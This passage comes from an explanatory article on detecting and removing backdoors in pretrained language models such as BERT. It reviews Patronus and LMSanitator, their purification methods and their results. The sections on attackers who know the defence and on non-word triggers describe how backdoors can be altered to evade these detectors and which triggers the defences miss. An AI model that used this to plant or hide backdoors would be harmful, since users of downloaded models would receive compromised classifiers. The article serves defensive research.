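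A separate mode searches for words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Choosing the tokens independently would mostly produce nonsense, so this mode picks from a dictionary of 7,000 whole words, each up to six tokens long.

### The two-threshold check

The search always returns some words, even from a clean model, so Patronus tests each candidate separately. $S_1$ is the cosine similarity between a text with the word and the same text without it. $S_2$ is the similarity between different texts that contain the word. Patronus classifies the word as a trigger if

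$$S_1<0.4\quad\text{and}\quad S_2>0.9$$

The table shows typical values from Zhao and colleagues' tests on BERT.

| Words tested | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight single-token candidates from a clean model | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.66 to 0.74 | none are triggers |
| Six planted single-token triggers, POR-1 | −0.03 to 0.17 | above 0.99 | all are triggers |
| An innocent candidate from the same POR-1 model | 0.93 | 0.72 | not a trigger |

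The gap is so wide that the exact thresholds matter little. The check was 98.7% accurate on a mixture of normal words and real triggers, and its accuracy stayed above 97% for any $S_1$ threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and any $S_2$ threshold from 0.85 to 0.95. With the same thresholds, it was 95.3% accurate on the decoder-only GPT-Neo.

### What Patronus finds

A model counts as backdoored if at least one trigger is confirmed. By this standard, Patronus detected 435 of 436 backdoored models after a single round of search. The paper reports recall of at least 98.3%, which is the figure for DeBERTa, the only model family with a miss.

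The detector raised no false alarms on 15 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of clean models would still flag none in a sample of 15 about one time in 20.

Finding every trigger is harder than finding one. After five rounds, Patronus recovered 99% to 100% of the single-token triggers and 77% to 86% of the whole-word triggers, depending on the attack. Zhao and colleagues suggest that splitting a word into several tokens spreads the backdoor across them, which weakens the gradient signal for each. A full search took about 25 minutes to an hour per model.

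They report that LMSanitator recovered fewer triggers (90% to 93% of the single tokens and 61% to 76% of the whole words) and usually took longer. But they tested their own adaptation of LMSanitator, which searches for words, and the original was designed to avoid that search. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

Patronus also flags many words that the attacker never chose. Only 41% of the flagged single tokens and 83% of the flagged whole words were planted triggers. The rest pass the two-threshold check because they also activate the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues attribute these extra triggers to training several triggers at once. Wei and colleagues similarly found output vectors that were mixtures of planted ones.

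### Training the backdoor away

Given a list of triggers, the simplest protection is to block any text that contains one. Patronus can also retrain the model in one of two ways.

Adversarial fine-tuning takes place while the user adapts the model. The user adds copies of the training texts with the recovered triggers inserted, but keeps the correct labels:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(F(x),y\big)+\sum_k\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(F(x\oplus t_k),y\big)$$

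$F$ is the whole classifier, $t_k$ is the $k$-th recovered trigger, and $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy loss. Training on the added copies pushes the classifier to change its response to the triggers, which training on the user's ordinary data alone does not do.

Adversarial pre-training repairs the encoder $M$ before anyone adapts it, and needs no labels:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k\sum_x\mathrm{MSE}\big(M(x\oplus t_k),\,M(x)\big)+\lambda\sum_k\sum_x\mathrm{MSE}\big(M(x),\,M_{freeze}(x)\big)$$

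The first term moves the output for a triggered text toward the output for the same text without the trigger. The second term, like the clean loss in POR and UOR, keeps the outputs for clean texts close to those of $M_{freeze}$, a frozen copy of the backdoored model. Using this copy is safe because its outputs for clean texts are normal. For BERT-base, this training needs three passes of about five and a half minutes each and 15 GB of graphics memory.

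The table gives the success rates of POR-2 in BERT.

| Task | No defence | Adversarial fine-tuning | Adversarial pre-training | Clean BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.6% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| IMDB | 99.7% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| OLID | 100.0% | 31.1% | 45.6% | 30.9% |
| Twitter | 99.7% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Enron | 35.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Lingspam | 98.1% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
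| SST-5 | 100.0% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 25.3% |
| AG News | 91.4% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Yelp | 95.4% | 8.8% | 8.2% | 12.1% |

Both methods reduce the attack's success rate to near that of a clean model on almost every task, and accuracy on clean text stays about the same. The clearest exception is adversarial pre-training on OLID, which leaves the success rate 15 points above the clean model's. On some tasks, adversarial fine-tuning lowers the success rate below the clean model's, probably because the extra copies train the classifier to ignore odd words in general.

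Zhao and colleagues plotted the model's representations after each method. Adversarial pre-training had merged the triggered texts with the clean ones. After adversarial fine-tuning, triggered texts still formed their own groups, but each group now lay in the region of its correct label. So this encoder still responds to the trigger, and only this task's labels are safe. If someone reused the encoder for another task, the backdoor might work again, though the paper does not test this.

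The purification also worked on larger and newer models. In GPT-Neo, it reduced NeuBA's success rate on Twitter from 95% to about 9%, the same as the baseline. In the embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5, it reduced POR-1's success rate on SST-2 from 100% to about 5%.

It is less clear what happens to triggers that the search misses. Zhao and colleagues argue that all triggers lead to one shared region of the output space, so correcting the response to most of them disables the rest. This conflicts with the third sign that Patronus relies on, that different triggers have different representations. The argument may hold for fragments or variants of a trigger that Patronus has found. Measuring the success rate of missed triggers separately would test whether it also holds for triggers with their own vectors, but the paper does not do this. This matters most for whole-word triggers, since Patronus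 missed 14% to 23% of them.

### Whether the defences would work on UOR

LMSanitator and Patronus have no published results against UOR. LMSanitator came out the same year as UOR and was tested against NeuBA, POR and BToP. Zhao and colleagues cite UOR in the Patronus paper, but all their experiments, including those in the appendices, use NeuBA or POR. Kim and colleagues did include UOR when they developed *Obliviate*, a defence for models that users adapt without changing the original weights.

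Patronus would probably detect UOR. Du and colleagues train their model to minimise almost the same loss that Patronus uses to search, so UOR's triggers should stand out at least as clearly as POR's. In the ideal arrangement for $n$ triggers, the cosine similarity between clean and triggered texts is $-1/n$, well below the threshold of 0.4. Most of UOR's triggers are also single tokens, which Patronus recovers best.

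LMSanitator's sign monitor is less certain to work against UOR. POR's target vectors consist entirely of 1s and −1s, so a small change in the output rarely flips a sign. UOR's learned vectors may have many entries close to zero, and a small change can flip the signs of those entries. LMSanitator's search for vectors does not depend on the signs, so it should be less affected, but both predictions need to be tested experimentally.

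### Attackers who know the defence

Both groups tried to defeat their own detectors by changing how they planted the backdoor. When Wei and colleagues planted only one or two vectors, LMSanitator still detected at least 90% of the backdoored models in three of the four architectures and 77% to 93% in RoBERTa-large. An attacker who plants so few vectors is also less likely to get the label they want.

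A second attempt made the outputs for triggered texts less alike, which weakens the collapse that LMSanitator looks for. This reduced detection but also made the attack less effective. The table shows how POR in RoBERTa-base changed as the researchers pushed harder for dissimilar outputs. The targeted rate counts only texts that receive the label associated with the trigger.

| | Any wrong label | Targeted label | Accuracy on clean text | Models detected |
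|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak version | 100% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Intermediate version | 78% | 38% | 89% | 50% |
| Strong version | 41% | 18% | 88% | 3% |

An attacker who wants a particular label gains little from this tradeoff, but one who only wants to cause errors does better because the intermediate version still disrupts most triggered texts and escapes detection half the time. The loss of accuracy might reveal the backdoor, but only to a user who has a clean model for comparison.

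Zhao and colleagues tried to suppress Patronus's three signs one at a time. Only one modified attack, a variant of POR that made the outputs for different triggers more alike, kept a high success rate. Patronus still recovered about 92% of the triggers overall, and retraining reduced the success rate on AG News from 100% to below 5%. The variant is also less useful to an attacker, because triggers with similar outputs tend to produce the same label. The experiments did not cover attacks that weaken several signs at once.

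### Triggers that are not words

Patronus can only find triggers that are in its vocabulary or dictionary. On POR models, its single-token mode missed whole-word triggers and its whole-word mode missed single-token ones, so a defender has to run both modes.

Backdoors such as SynGhost respond to sentence structure, so ONION has no odd word to remove, and LMSanitator's procedure of deleting words until the input is no longer flagged would have no specific word to delete. LMSanitator's search for output vectors might still work, since it does not require knowing what the trigger looks like. It detected two- and three-word triggers as well as single words, but nobody has shown that seven inserted vectors can imitate the effect of a sentence structure.

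Zhao and colleagues argue that triggers based on writing style are easy to catch by other means. They rewrote texts in the style of the Bible and found that hardly any of the original words remained. The rewritten texts also had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.88 for clean texts.

Both observations are of limited practical use. A deployed filter receives only the rewritten message, so it cannot compare the wording with an original. The high similarity appears only across many rewritten texts, and an attacker might send just one. Zhao and colleagues also did not test Patronus on a pre-trained model with this kind of backdoor. The word-based defences therefore still largely do not cover SynGhost.

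### What a user of a downloaded model can check

The first check is to confirm the publisher's exact name. Du and colleagues warn that an attacker can publish a model under a name that differs from a well-known one by a letter or two. Like a checksum, this check does not protect against a dishonest publisher.

The best time to scan the model is before adapting it. Both detectors need ordinary text, a graphics processor and the model's weights, all of which a user who can fine-tune a model already has. Because they need the weights, they cannot scan a model that is available only through an online service. LMSanitator suits a user who will keep the weights frozen, because the vectors it recovers can then be used to monitor incoming texts. Patronus suits a user who will fine-tune the model, because the words it recovers remain valid afterwards.

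A user can also apply the two-threshold check without any search, because $S_1$ and $S_2$ can be computed for one word at a time. Testing all 30,000 or so tokens in BERT's vocabulary on ten short texts each would take about 300,000 model runs, a modest job for one graphics processor. Neither group tested this approach, and it would miss most triggers made of several tokens.

An alarm needs checking before the user concludes that a model has a backdoor. LMSanitator raised false alarms on 29 of 480 clean models, or 6%. If one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor, there would be about 66 false alarms for every real one. Measuring $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the suspected words is a quick way to tell real alarms from false ones, because a working trigger word should differ sharply from ordinary words on both.

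If the backdoor is real, the safest response is to use a different model, as Wei and colleagues suggest. A user who has no alternative can apply adversarial pre-training and then scan the model again. Ordinary fine-tuning is not a substitute, because POR survived it on most tasks in these tests.

After adaptation, the user can test the classifier by inserting rare words into validation texts that it labels correctly. If one word makes the classifier give the same label to texts with different true labels, the user should investigate that word.
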